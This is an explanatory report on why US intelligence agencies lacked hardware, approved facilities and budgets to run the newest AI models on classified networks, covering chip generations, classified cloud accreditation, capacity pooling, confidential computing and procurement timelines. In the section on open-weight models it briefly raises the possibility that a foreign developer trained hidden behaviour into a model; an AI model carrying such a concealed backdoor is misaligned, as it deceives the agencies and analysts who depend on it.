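An agency usually can't put the rack in a room built for older servers. SemiAnalysis' figures imply that the rack needs about 135 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, compared with about 11 for an eight-GPU H100 server. Air can cool the H100 server, but Advanced HPC's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* explains that the rack needs liquid cooling because it produces so much heat in one cabinet. A room without the necessary pipes, pumps and power supply needs building work before the rack can run. Spreading the GPUs over several cabinets would lose the fast links that connect them within one.

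### Software for one machine

Kimi K3 shows that a hardware requirement can come from software. Hyperstack wrote in July 2026 that the official instructions for running the model with vLLM required at least Blackwell chips. The company ran it on 32 H100s anyway, and chat, tool use and image input all worked. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) had announced support for Hopper at launch, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists the H200 as verified on two servers.

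But Kimi K3 ran poorly on Hopper chips such as the H200. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* covers 35 configurations and lists no result at 30 tokens a second per user or faster. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T* gives 70 tokens a second per H200 and 8,117 per GB200 GPU, but this 116-fold ratio is not a fair comparison of two busy systems because the H200 figure is for about one request at a time and is repeated at every speed. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* gives only 4,579 tokens a second per GPU at a slightly lower speed per user, so results for this model vary widely with the setup, even on the same chip.

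SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes Hopper's poor performance partly to the size of the model and partly to the fact that nobody had written the specially tuned kernels Hopper needed. Kernels are the small programs that carry out calculations on a GPU. SemiAnalysis concluded that the main constraint was less the hardware than the lack of anyone working on it.

SemiAnalysis reported that such work raised the output of a chip from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 26 days. Software tuned for one generation of chips may do little for another. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) found that training the same model needed "fundamentally different optimization stacks" on the H100 and the GB200. Engineers mainly had to hide the time GPUs spent communicating on the H100, while on the GB200 they had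 to stop the CPU from holding up the GPUs.

"Require" therefore most likely means that OpenAI built and supported the newest versions only for Grace Blackwell. OpenAI could probably have adapted them to Hopper, but it released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within about five months and would have had to tune and test each one on the older chips. The agencies could not have done this themselves without access to OpenAI's private software.

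This would also explain why the agencies had trouble even with testing, which takes only a few dozen GPUs. If they had that many H100s free, the obstacle was probably the software or OpenAI's support for older hardware. The number format may also have contributed, but OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5.5 uses 4-bit weights. Even if it does, Hopper chips can convert such weights to a larger format before calculating, as they do for Kimi K3.

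### Mythos on older chips

According to the May report, Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. The Decoder wrote that the agencies lacked the chips to run current models from OpenAI "and others", but the original article named only ChatGPT as requiring Grace Blackwell.

Mythos was one of the most capable models of its time, so if it ran on older chips, as claimed, frontier ability did not in itself depend on Blackwell. The difference may have come from how each company built its software. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Already supporting several kinds of chip may make it easier to add another, but Anthropic has not confirmed that this is why Mythos ran on older ones.

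It is hard to tell from "can also run" how useful Mythos was on those chips, because Volz and Barnes did not name them or give the speed or the number of users. If Mythos slows down as much on older hardware as DeepSeek R1 does, a cluster of H100s that could serve a small team of specialists well would be far too small for a whole agency.

### Making do with older hardware

An agency can get more from its older chips by accepting slower answers. In SemiAnalysis' test of DeepSeek R1, each H100 produced 3.7 times as many tokens when each user received 54 tokens a second instead of 100. That is still much faster than people read, so someone asking questions loses little. The delay matters more for agents, which may write tens of thousands of tokens to finish a task. Slow service works well for jobs that can run overnight.

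Anthropic offers the same trade-off in the other direction with its fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which gave answers about 2.5 times as quickly for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues explain that the extra speed needed no new hardware.

Storing a model's weights at lower precision saves memory. Discoverer lists Kimi K2.6 at about 2 TB with 16-bit weights and 594 GB with 4-bit weights. The smaller version fits on one H200 server and leaves more than 500 GB for caches and other software. But the H200 and other Hopper chips have no built-in 4-bit arithmetic, so on them 4-bit weights save memory and fetching time without the full gain in calculation speed.

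SemiAnalysis compared the cost of running Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 with 4-bit weights on the H200, a Hopper chip, and the B200, a Blackwell chip. Blackwell's 4-bit format on the B200 was 2.7 to 3 times cheaper per token than an older 4-bit format on the H200, and about 2.5 to 2.7 times cheaper than the older format on the B200. Most of Blackwell's advantage in this test therefore came from the new format, which Hopper cannot use directly.

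Lowering a model's precision loses some accuracy. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher with 8-bit weights than with 4-bit ones, but they used an easy maths test and warned that real users might notice a larger difference. An agency would have to test the lower-precision model on its own work. For a closed model such as ChatGPT, OpenAI would also have to supply the lower-precision version.

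Smaller models avoid most of the hardware problem. A developer can make one by distillation, training it on the answers of a larger model. A model with 200 billion parameters at 1 byte each would take up 200 GB, less than a third of an H100 server's memory. A small model may be good enough to translate messages, sort documents or write summaries, but it usually knows fewer obscure facts and is more likely to fail at long tasks in which each step depends on the last. Those weaknesses could matter a great deal to an analyst looking for a connection that others have missed.

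Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and adapt the software to any chip, so an agency could tune one for its H100s without waiting for the developer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b can run on a single H100. But open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, and the agency needs skilled engineers to make a large one run well. Many of the strongest are Chinese, including the Kimi and DeepSeek models in these benchmarks, and a US spy agency would have to consider whether the developer had trained hidden behaviour into them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is an American alternative.

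An agency could also keep using an older closed model. GPT-5.2 was only five months old when the May report appeared, and OpenAI had deployed it partly on Hopper chips. It was less capable than GPT-5.5, particularly at programming and long tasks, but it may have been adequate for much routine work.

### Does waiting solve the problem?

An agency could also wait, because newer chips and better software make a given level of ability cheaper to run. How much waiting would help depends on how fast costs fall. If, for illustration, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year, the invented agency that needs 1,400 GPUs at peak would need about 110 a year later for the same ability.

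This calculation is too optimistic for an agency with a fixed stock of old chips. Part of any fall in cost comes from newer hardware, so the agency would benefit only from better models and software, and only if developers still tuned them for its chips. A cheaper model may also match the benchmark score of the expensive one it replaces but do worse at intelligence work.

Falling costs help an agency that needs only last year's ability. A model that translates intercepted messages well enough today will still be good enough when a cheaper one can match it. Waiting is much less attractive when an opponent may already have something better. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws so well that Anthropic at first shared it with only a few organisations. If the NSA has to find those flaws before a foreign government does, getting the same ability more cheaply a year later may be too late.

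## Why can classified systems not use chips in commercial data centres?

Commercial data centres have the chips that OpenAI built its newest models for, but US security rules do not let an agency send classified documents there. Those documents may go only onto computers in approved buildings, on isolated networks, managed by people with security clearances. The chips can be the same as those in commercial use, but before a cloud company can use them for classified work, it has to install them at an approved site, or close off part of a commercial site and get it approved. According to the May report, companies cannot make such a conversion quickly.

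### Secret and top-secret clouds

The US government classifies information as Secret if its release could seriously damage national security, and as Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. The two levels have separate networks and largely separate rules.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, sets the department's rules for cloud companies. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) sorts cloud services into impact levels according to the sensitivity of the data. Impact Level 6, the highest, covers information up to Secret, and Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover unclassified information. At Level 6 a company must use dedicated machines in a building approved for classified work. Staff with access to the systems must be US citizens with at least a Secret clearance, and even cleaners need a background check or an escort to enter the server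 room.

The Level 6 machines and the systems the company uses to manage them must also form a closed environment. A commercial provider normally controls many data centres through shared software that installs updates and detects faults. For a classified cloud, it has to set up a second copy of that software inside the closed environment and have separate staff run it. DISA expects the classified service to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial one. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a Secret cloud of this kind that connects directly to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network.

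Approval at this level takes two steps. DISA first decides whether the cloud service is secure enough to hold the department's information, and then the office that wants to use the service has to accept the risk for its own data. A chatbot that runs on an approved cloud still needs its own approval.

DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), a companion guide for offices that use the cloud, does not cover work classified above Secret. The intelligence agencies have their own clouds for that work, under directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

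Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ODNI, 2010), requires agencies to process all sensitive compartmented information in facilities known as SCIFs, which must be accredited before they are used for this purpose. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that only people approved for a particular programme may see, usually because it could reveal a source or a method. The threats include spies collecting the electronic emissions of computer equipment, according to SIA (2026), the security industry's trade association.

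Directive 705 lets the head of an agency waive some building requirements for a documented mission need. But other agencies are entitled to use a SCIF only if it was accredited without a waiver, so a waiver could get one agency's chips running sooner and leave the others unable to share them. The directive also originally let agencies keep existing SCIFs under earlier standards until their next accreditation, but SIA reports that a January 2025 memorandum requires every SCIF in the United States to meet the directive's standards by the end of 2028.

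Under the current version of ODNI's Directive 503, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, signed in October 2024, a security assessor examines a computer system and a government official then decides whether it may operate, with or without conditions. The assessor and the official cannot be the same person. The official has to approve each system separately at each classification level and in each environment, so approval on an unclassified network does not carry over to a top-secret one.

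The directive also tells agencies to accept one another's assessments as far as possible, which should prevent a lot of repeated work. They should still test any differences in configuration, and moving a model from Hopper servers to a Grace Blackwell rack would presumably count as one.

### The companies that run them

In 2013, the CIA gave Amazon a $600 million contract, on behalf of all the intelligence agencies, that brought commercial cloud computing into top-secret work. Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to ‘phenomenal partnership’* (2024) reports that many intelligence officials considered the move risky at the time. AWS opened its first top-secret region (a group of data centres run as a unit) in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. AWS's *Top Secret Cloud* advertises complete physical and network isolation, with cleared US citizens on duty at all hours.

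In November 2020 the CIA awarded a second contract to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, which would compete for individual orders. Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020) reports that it could be worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. Only Amazon already had approval to host top-secret data. The other four still needed it, and Microsoft was the closest to getting it.

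Microsoft opened its own top-secret cloud in August 2021. According to Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*, the cloud had approval under both directives and offered more than 60 services at launch. The NSA has a separate $10 billion contract with Amazon. Scott Fear, the agency's chief information officer, said in December 2024 that the NSA was three or four years into moving its capabilities to Amazon's cloud. He also said that it had traditionally been difficult to get new technologies into the agency's isolated systems.

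A company with one kind of approval may wait years for another. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, authorised its first cloud for secret and restricted data in mid-2026, as FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports. Restricted data is a legal category for information about nuclear weapons. The agency worked with Amazon, which had by then hosted top-secret intelligence for 12 years.

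### From the developer to a top-secret network

Once a developer and an agency have a contract, a model has to pass through several stages before analysts can use it, and only some of these stages depend on chips.

| Stage | Does it need chips on the classified network? | What else can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the software to run without the internet | Only for final checks | Engineers' time |
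| Moving the weights inside | No | Approved equipment and people to handle the transfer |
| Security review of the files and software | Mostly no | Number of cleared reviewers |
| Installation | Yes, enough to hold at least one copy | Building, power and cooling |
| Testing | Yes, usually dozens | Testers and suitable classified material |
| Permission to operate | No | The official's decision |
| Updating to a new version | Yes, and perhaps newer ones | A repeat of the earlier stages |

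Transferring the weights should be quick. Somebody has to carry them in on a storage device or send them through equipment that only lets data in. The hypothetical model from earlier takes up 2 TB, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 33 minutes to copy at 1 GB a second.

Reviewers then need to confirm that the files are the ones the developer sent, and look for flaws or hidden code in the program that runs the model. Adapting that program can take longer, because a commercial AI service usually depends on other online services to log users in, filter requests and record faults. On an isolated network, engineers have to copy or replace each of these services.

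*Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that, in the first documented case, Microsoft took 18 months to put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 onto an isolated top-secret cloud. William Chappell, a Microsoft executive, said no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before. He also said his team had not been sure how to do it when they started in 2022, so some of that time was due to the project being the first of its kind.

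The work included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. If the classified model runs on that machine, which is unclear, then a company can convert commercial equipment for classified use, given a year or more.

The model went live on 2 May 2024 but still needed testing and accreditation. Chappell said that about 10,000 people could theoretically use it. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced on 16 January, eight and a half months after the launch, that the service offering OpenAI's models had permission to operate under Directive 503. A chip shortage is unlikely to have caused this wait, because the model was already answering questions. The approval may have come earlier than the announcement, since Microsoft announced it together with those of 25 other products and may have delayed the news to announce them all at once.

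Approval at one level did not extend to the others. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates the same service's approval to September 2024 for Impact Levels 4 and 5, and to early February 2025 for Level 6, which covers Secret data. The Level 6 approval came a few weeks after the one for the top-secret cloud.

A model on such a network also does not change after installation, so the operator has to install a new version to improve it. Microsoft made its GPT-4 model static so that it could read secret files but not learn from them and later reveal their contents to somebody else.

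By the end of 2025, Microsoft could do this much faster. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *gpt-5.2*, dates the version 11 December. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) followed five weeks later, on 15 January, and attributes the accelerated schedule to demand from government customers. The service already had its approvals and suitable chips, which probably also helped. Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025) had announced on 4 December that both clouds had H200s, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 partly on Hopper chips like these.

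GPT-5.2 reached a top-secret network in five weeks, which is some of the best public evidence that hardware mattered in May 2026. Given that speed, slow approvals alone do not easily explain why agencies had trouble with GPT-5.3-Codex, the February model that OpenAI ran only on Grace Blackwell. GPT-5.5 is a weaker example because it was only 29 days old when the May report appeared. At GPT-5.2's speed, it would not have arrived yet even with the right chips.

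The comparison is also weak because Microsoft's dates apply to its own cloud, while the agencies reportedly relied mainly on Amazon's. Adding an OpenAI model to Amazon's cloud for the first time might take much longer than updating one on Microsoft's.

### Why separate networks need more chips

An isolated network needs its own copy of each model. It also needs its own spare chips for busy periods, because it cannot use chips outside the network.

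Suppose an average of 900 GPUs are busy during working hours, and the operator adds a reserve of twice the square root of the average. One shared pool then needs 900 + (2 × 30) = 960 GPUs. If nine separate networks divide the same work equally, each has an average load of 100 and needs 100 + (2 × 10) = 120 GPUs. That makes 1,080 in total, 12.5% more than the shared pool.

The square root comes from assuming that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that each occupies one GPU. The usual variation in demand, its standard deviation, is then the square root of the average, and a reserve of twice that amount above average demand is enough about 98% of the time. A shared pool needs a smaller reserve than separate pools do in total, because one group of users is often busy when another is quiet.

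Separation can require even more GPUs under less simplified assumptions. Each copy of the invented model needs 32 H100s, so each small network would need 128 GPUs to run four whole copies, rather than 120. If each job uses 16 GPUs at once, as a large batch of agents might, the variation in demand becomes four times as large.

| Assumption | One pool | Nine pools | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request uses one GPU | 960 | 1,080 | 12.5% |
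| Same, but GPUs come in groups of 32 | 960 | 1,152 | 20% |
| Each job uses 16 GPUs at once | 1,140 | 1,620 | 42% |

Separating the networks requires fewer extra chips when they are busy at the same time. If a crisis sends every analyst to the model at once, quiet periods on one network no longer offset busy periods on another, and a shared pool needs as large a reserve as the nine networks combined.

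There may also be far fewer than nine pools. DISA allows federal agencies to share hardware at the Secret level if software keeps their data apart, and the CIA's first Amazon contract served all the intelligence agencies. With two equal pools, one for each classification level, the first row's total would be about 985, less than 3% above the single pool's.

Small networks need the most extra GPUs, relative to their workload, when they are kept separate. Nine networks that each have only enough work for one GPU would still need 32 GPUs each to hold the model, or 288 in all, although a single copy on 32 GPUs could handle all the work. This could matter a great deal for testing, or for a small office whose data nobody else may see.

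Providers also keep spare capacity in case a whole site fails. Amazon's second top-secret region is more than 1,000 miles from its first, which is in northern Virginia, according to Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021). Microsoft's two are more than 100 miles apart, according to Nextgov's *What a Top Secret Cloud Means for Microsoft* (2021). If a provider has two equal regions and each must be able to carry the whole load alone, it needs twice as many chips as the load requires. A commercial service with ten equal sites needs only 11% more chips than the load requires to survive the loss of one. The agencies may not demand this much protection for AI models, and they could let less urgent work stop when a site fails.

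For a large network, the extra reserve is probably a smaller problem than having no outside supply when demand jumps. A company that suddenly needs three times its usual computing power can try to rent it for a week, but an agency can use only what its provider has already installed inside the boundary. The provider also cannot rent those chips to ordinary customers at night, when analysts go home, which makes a large reserve expensive to keep.

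### Working on unclassified networks instead

Former intelligence officials worried about the workaround of moving certain problems to unclassified networks. These networks use the same internet and commercial data centres as the public, so they have access to the newest chips.

An analyst using an AI model in a commercial data centre could reveal secrets through questions alone, without copying any classified documents. Suppose an NSA analyst asks the model to look for flaws in a router that only one foreign ministry uses. The question contains nothing classified, but anyone who learns where it came from can guess the target. Similarly, a week of harmless questions about one harbour's tides, patrol boats and local dialect could reveal a planned operation.

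On a commercial service, the provider's computers process users' questions and may store them, so a dishonest employee or a hacker might read them. Microsoft promises that questions and answers in its top-secret cloud stay inside the cloud's boundary and that OpenAI cannot see them.

Putting classified information on a system not approved to hold it is also hard to undo. DISA calls this a data spill and requires staff to report it immediately. In a cloud, it is hard to tell which disks hold the data, so the usual remedy is to delete its encryption key. This makes stored copies unreadable but doesn't help if someone has already read them.

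The workaround is much safer for material that is already public. In 2023 the CIA launched a service similar to ChatGPT for unclassified work. Its chief information officer, La'Naia Jones, said in 2024 that the agency was looking at generative AI for its open-source branch, which studies public information. Programmers can also write and test software on an unclassified network and then move it to a classified one, a practice that Microsoft calls "build low and deploy high".

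Agencies can also do early testing of models in commercial data centres. An agency could use public texts to check whether a new version of ChatGPT translates Persian better than the last, and use its scarce classified chips only for models that pass. It would still have to test those models on real intercepts, which may be full of slang, code words and audio transcription errors that public texts lack.

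Unclassified clouds reserved for government customers suit sensitive but unclassified work better than the public internet does, though the rules still bar secret documents from them. At Impact Level 5, a provider must keep government data on hardware physically separate from that of private customers, so fewer outsiders could see an analyst's questions. New models can reach these clouds fairly soon. Microsoft made three GPT-5.6 models available in its unclassified government cloud in September 2026, according to *Azure Government*, its list of government cloud announcements.

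### Could encryption make shared hardware safe?

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to calculate with it, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's other software cannot inspect.

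Before sending anything, the customer can request a signed statement from the processor identifying its hardware and the software it is running, a check called attestation. The customer releases the decryption key only if the statement is correct. In principle, an agency could use this to run a model on secret documents in a commercial data centre without the data centre's owner being able to read them.

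Microsoft made confidential computing available at every US classification level in March 2026, according to *Announcing general availability of Azure Confidential Computing (ACC) virtual machines*. The company offered it as an additional protection inside the government clouds, not as a reason to move classified work out of them. The announcement covers virtual machines on AMD processors and does not mention GPUs. Nvidia builds a similar feature into its recent GPUs, but a frontier model would need protection across dozens of GPUs and the links between them.

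The official rules make no exception for processors that encrypt their memory. DISA requires dedicated hardware for Secret data whether or not the data is encrypted. It warns that attackers can exploit flaws in the software that separates customers on a shared machine and in the systems that manage the machine. Directive 705 applies wherever an agency processes compartmented information, and encrypting the processors' memory does not make a commercial server hall a SCIF.

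There are good technical reasons for this caution. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from processors with such protections, in some cases by attaching equipment to the memory of a machine in their possession. A foreign intelligence service might be able to do the same by getting an agent hired at a commercial data centre. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, because the attestation depends on the chip maker's keys.

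Even if an agency encrypted its data, the owner of the data centre could still see when the agency was using its machines and how heavily. An observer who saw a sudden rise in the NSA's use at three in the morning might infer that something was happening.

Confidential computing could be useful sooner within a classified cloud, where agencies already work in approved buildings with cleared staff. Some agencies may want their own machines to keep especially sensitive data from one another. If they trusted the processor to keep their data separate, they could share machines and keep fewer in reserve, without any change to the rules on buildings.

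## Why had the agencies not prepared for the demand?

Slow budgeting and a lack of suitable buildings probably held the agencies back more than poor forecasts or the worldwide chip shortage. Agencies began planning their 2026 budgets in spring 2024, just after Nvidia announced its liquid-cooled Blackwell racks, but Congress did not provide the full year's money until February 2026. By then OpenAI was designing its models for those racks.

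### Did the experts get it wrong?

According to the May report, new models used more computing power than many technology experts had expected a year or two earlier, between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Forecasts from that period varied widely, and one that predicted some of the fastest growth was among the most accurate.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* that by about 2026 the largest AI training cluster would have the computing power of roughly a million H100s. Epoch AI later found that the record for computing power in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record in September 2024 was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At that rate it would have reached 800,000 by June 2026, close to Aschenbrenner's prediction.

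Epoch AI's own figures from April 2025 were lower. After studying over 500 AI supercomputers, it reported that the performance of the leading ones had grown 2.5-fold a year. Extending that trend from September 2024 gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026, well below 800,000 but still five times the starting point.

The companies that buy most of the chips also spent more than they had planned. In January and February 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta announced plans for a combined capital spending of roughly $320 billion that year, mostly on data centres. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their plans later that year. SemiAnalysis forecast that the four companies would spend about $600 billion in 2026, a figure mentioned in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with the firm's founder, Dylan Patel.

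The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, also from April 2025, expected the electricity use of all data centres to grow 15% a year, from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030. It is too early to judge that forecast, and electricity use is a poor guide to computing power because newer chips do more work with the same energy. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites an estimate by Stanford University's AI Index that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. An official who used the 15% figure to predict how many chips an agency would need could have underestimated the number by a very large factor.

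The best evidence that the demand was a surprise comes from rental prices. Renting an old chip normally gets cheaper as better ones arrive. But Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis in March, reported that on-demand prices were still rising even for Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Even Anthropic, which had strong commercial reasons to secure enough chips, ran short. The same article reported that Anthropic had added $6 billion to its annualised revenue in February alone, and would have added more with more computing power.

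The claim in the May report therefore holds for many experts, but not all. How much customers would use the models was probably the hardest thing to foresee, especially once AI agents began to consume far more tokens per task than chatbots. This only partly excuses the agencies. Even Epoch's cautious trend implied a sixfold increase over two years, and an agency that had planned for half of that would have been much better prepared than one that planned for no growth.

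### From a plan to a working machine

According to *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), federal agencies usually start planning their budgets about 18 months before a fiscal year begins and send their requests to the White House budget office in September, 13 months before it begins. The budget office then adjusts the requests, the president sends a combined proposal to Congress, and Congress decides how much to provide. The 2026 fiscal year began on 1 October 2025.

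The CIA and NSA budgets are in a classified annex to the Pentagon's annual spending act. The table lists the act's dates, taken from *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), beside the chips and AI models of the time.

| Date | Step in the 2026 budget | Chips and models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Agencies begin planning | Hopper on sale, Blackwell just announced; Claude 3 Opus |
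| September 2024 | Requests usually due at the budget office | OpenAI releases o1-preview, its first reasoning model |
| May and June 2025 | President's request goes public in stages | Blackwell on sale |
| 1 October 2025 | Fiscal year begins without a budget; government shuts down for 42 days | GPT-5 |
| 12 November 2025 | Temporary funding starts | GPT-5.2 follows in December |
| 3 February 2026 | Full-year funding becomes law | GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI ran only on Grace Blackwell |

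Agencies that kept to this calendar planned their fiscal 2026 spending before they could have used a reasoning model. Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 went live only in May 2024. Epoch AI lists o1-preview, an early reasoning model, at 50% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. By July 2025, three months before the fiscal year began, xAI's Grok 4 scored 87%.

The delays in Congress added another four months. Under the temporary funding, the Pentagon could not spend 2026 money on new research and development programmes or buy equipment faster than before. These limits may have mattered less for AI chips than for weapons, because the agencies mostly rent computing power under existing cloud contracts, and an order under one of those contracts might not have counted as a new programme.

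Once the agency has the money, it still has to place an order, and the provider has to prepare a building, install the equipment and get it approved. Microsoft's GPT-4 project took 18 months. If a Grace Blackwell system took as long from February 2026, it would start operating in August 2027, more than three years after the agency first planned for it.

A simple formula shows why such a delay is so damaging when demand grows quickly:

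- Share of need covered = 1 ÷ (yearly growth)^(years of delay)

Suppose an agency in spring 2024 asks for exactly the computing power it needs at the time, and its need grows 2.5-fold a year. The purchase would cover 16% of the need after two years and about 5% after three years and four months. If the need grows 50% a year instead, the purchase would cover 26% after three years and four months. The agencies have not published how fast their needs grew, so these growth rates are only illustrations.

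In principle, an agency can plan for growth. *Intelligence Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Evaluation (IPPBE) Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) explains that each intelligence agency submits estimates for the coming budget year and the four after it. But a planner in 2024 would have had to request several times the computing power that existing models needed, for models that did not yet exist, and defend the request against programmes with a definite use for the money.

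Officials knew that budgeting and procurement were slow. The Pentagon starts its own budget cycle more than two years before the money is due to be spent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). In March 2024, a commission that Congress had set up to study the process recommended replacing it, partly to make it more flexible. FedScoop reported that Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, told an Amazon conference in 2026 that his agency could not keep up with AI on "a five- to seven-year procurement cycle". He saw cloud services as the solution because the provider replaces the hardware, but the provider still needs an approved building for the new machines.

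The government had faster ways to get money than an ordinary budget request. The White House can revise its request while Congress is considering it, and agencies have limited powers to move existing funds. In July 2025, Congress also passed a separate law with $156.2 billion for defence, available until the end of the 2029 fiscal year. It is not public whether any of that money went towards chips for classified systems. In 2026, the administration redirected $800 million of existing funds towards computing capacity. The budget calendar explains why an ordinary request took two years, but not why senior officials waited until 2026 to bypass it.

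### Could the agencies have afforded it?

The May report says the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did not set aside enough money in past years to build facilities for the newest chips. It does not say whether the agencies never asked for the money, the White House turned them down, or Congress refused. The published budget totals rule out very little, but they give an idea of how tight money was.

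The National Intelligence Program covers the NSA's strategic work and all of the CIA. ExecutiveGov reports that Congress gave it $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, $73.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and $78.1 billion in fiscal 2026. The totals for 2024 and 2025 include supplemental funding.

The fall in 2025 began with the White House, which had requested only $73.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). For 2026, the administration requested $81.9 billion, and Congress provided $3.8 billion less. Even if Congress had provided that $3.8 billion and the agencies had spent it all on computing, it would have covered only 42% of the $9 billion they were seeking by May 2026.

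That $9 billion equals about 11.5% of the program's 2026 budget, too much for the agencies to find by trimming other work. The published request for 2027 shows no increase to cover it. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), issued a month before the May report, gives $81.9 billion, the same as the year before. The chip money may be inside that total, at the expense of something else, or the White House may have requested it separately. It could also be in the separate military intelligence budget, for which ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* reports a 2027 request of $50 billion, about 49% more than the 2026 request.

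The agencies could easily have afforded a smaller start. The hypothetical agency with 20,000 staff needed about 1,400 GPUs at peak, which would fill 20 Grace Blackwell racks. At $4 million each, these would cost $80 million, or about 0.1% of the 2026 budget. Buildings, electricity, staff and spare capacity would add to this, but probably not enough to make it unaffordable. The size of the total budget therefore does not explain why the agencies lacked even a modest number of the new racks. Either they gave other things priority, or they expected their providers to meet the demand.

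The cloud providers also had reason to wait, because a company that installs chips in a classified cloud before an agency has promised to pay may be left with expensive idle machines. Amazon announced a $50 billion expansion of its government cloud in 2025, but new data centres take time to build.

### Why were chips scarce everywhere?

The parts of a modern AI chip come from different factories. The logic die does the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sit next to it and hold the model's weights and caches. Advanced packaging joins the two on a layer of very fine wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the logic dies, calls its version of this packaging CoWoS.

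Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging by value, but only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut logic dies. The rest of the wafers went into phones, personal computers and other products. If Nvidia wants more logic dies, it can outbid a maker of phone chips. But almost all the other buyers of HBM and advanced packaging are AI companies too, so the industry can make many more AI chips only by adding factory capacity.

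Manufacturers have been slow to add capacity. The analyst Ben Bajarin told Tom's Hardware that they did not want to be stuck with capacity they could not use "seven or eight years from now". A factory takes years to pay for itself, and demand for AI could fall much sooner. By March 2026, logic chips had also become scarce. Chiam and colleagues listed a shortage of wafers made with one of TSMC's most advanced processes among the industry's main problems.

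Large customers respond to scarcity by ordering early. Nvidia reserves production at TSMC well in advance, and the biggest cloud companies commit to buying its chips long before they can switch them on. The TSMC chapter of the interview with Patel describes Nvidia as having secured its share early while Google was squeezed. The cloud companies are also willing to spend almost everything they earn. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A customer who arrives with new money in 2026 has to wait behind these orders or pay more.

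Supply was nevertheless growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI notes that the rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, an exceptional peak.

The capacity to run agents grew even faster, 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch calculated the combined capacity of all AI chips sold to date, using an index of how many agent requests each type could serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the study, explains that each request in the model has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 more, so capacity depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. By this measure, a GB300, the later version of Grace Blackwell, has eight times the capacity of an H200.

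The index is theoretical and leaves out software quality. When Epoch checked it against the model Kimi K3, a real GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Epoch also expects slower growth, partly because the jump from Hopper to Blackwell was unusually large. It estimates that Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, will have about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per GPU.

Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the world's capacity for AI agents by mid-2026, but only half of its peak computing power. An agency that had only Hopper chips lacked the hardware behind most of the growth in capacity for agents. If its stock of chips did not change during the year in which the world's capacity rose 4.6-fold, its share of that capacity fell by 78%.

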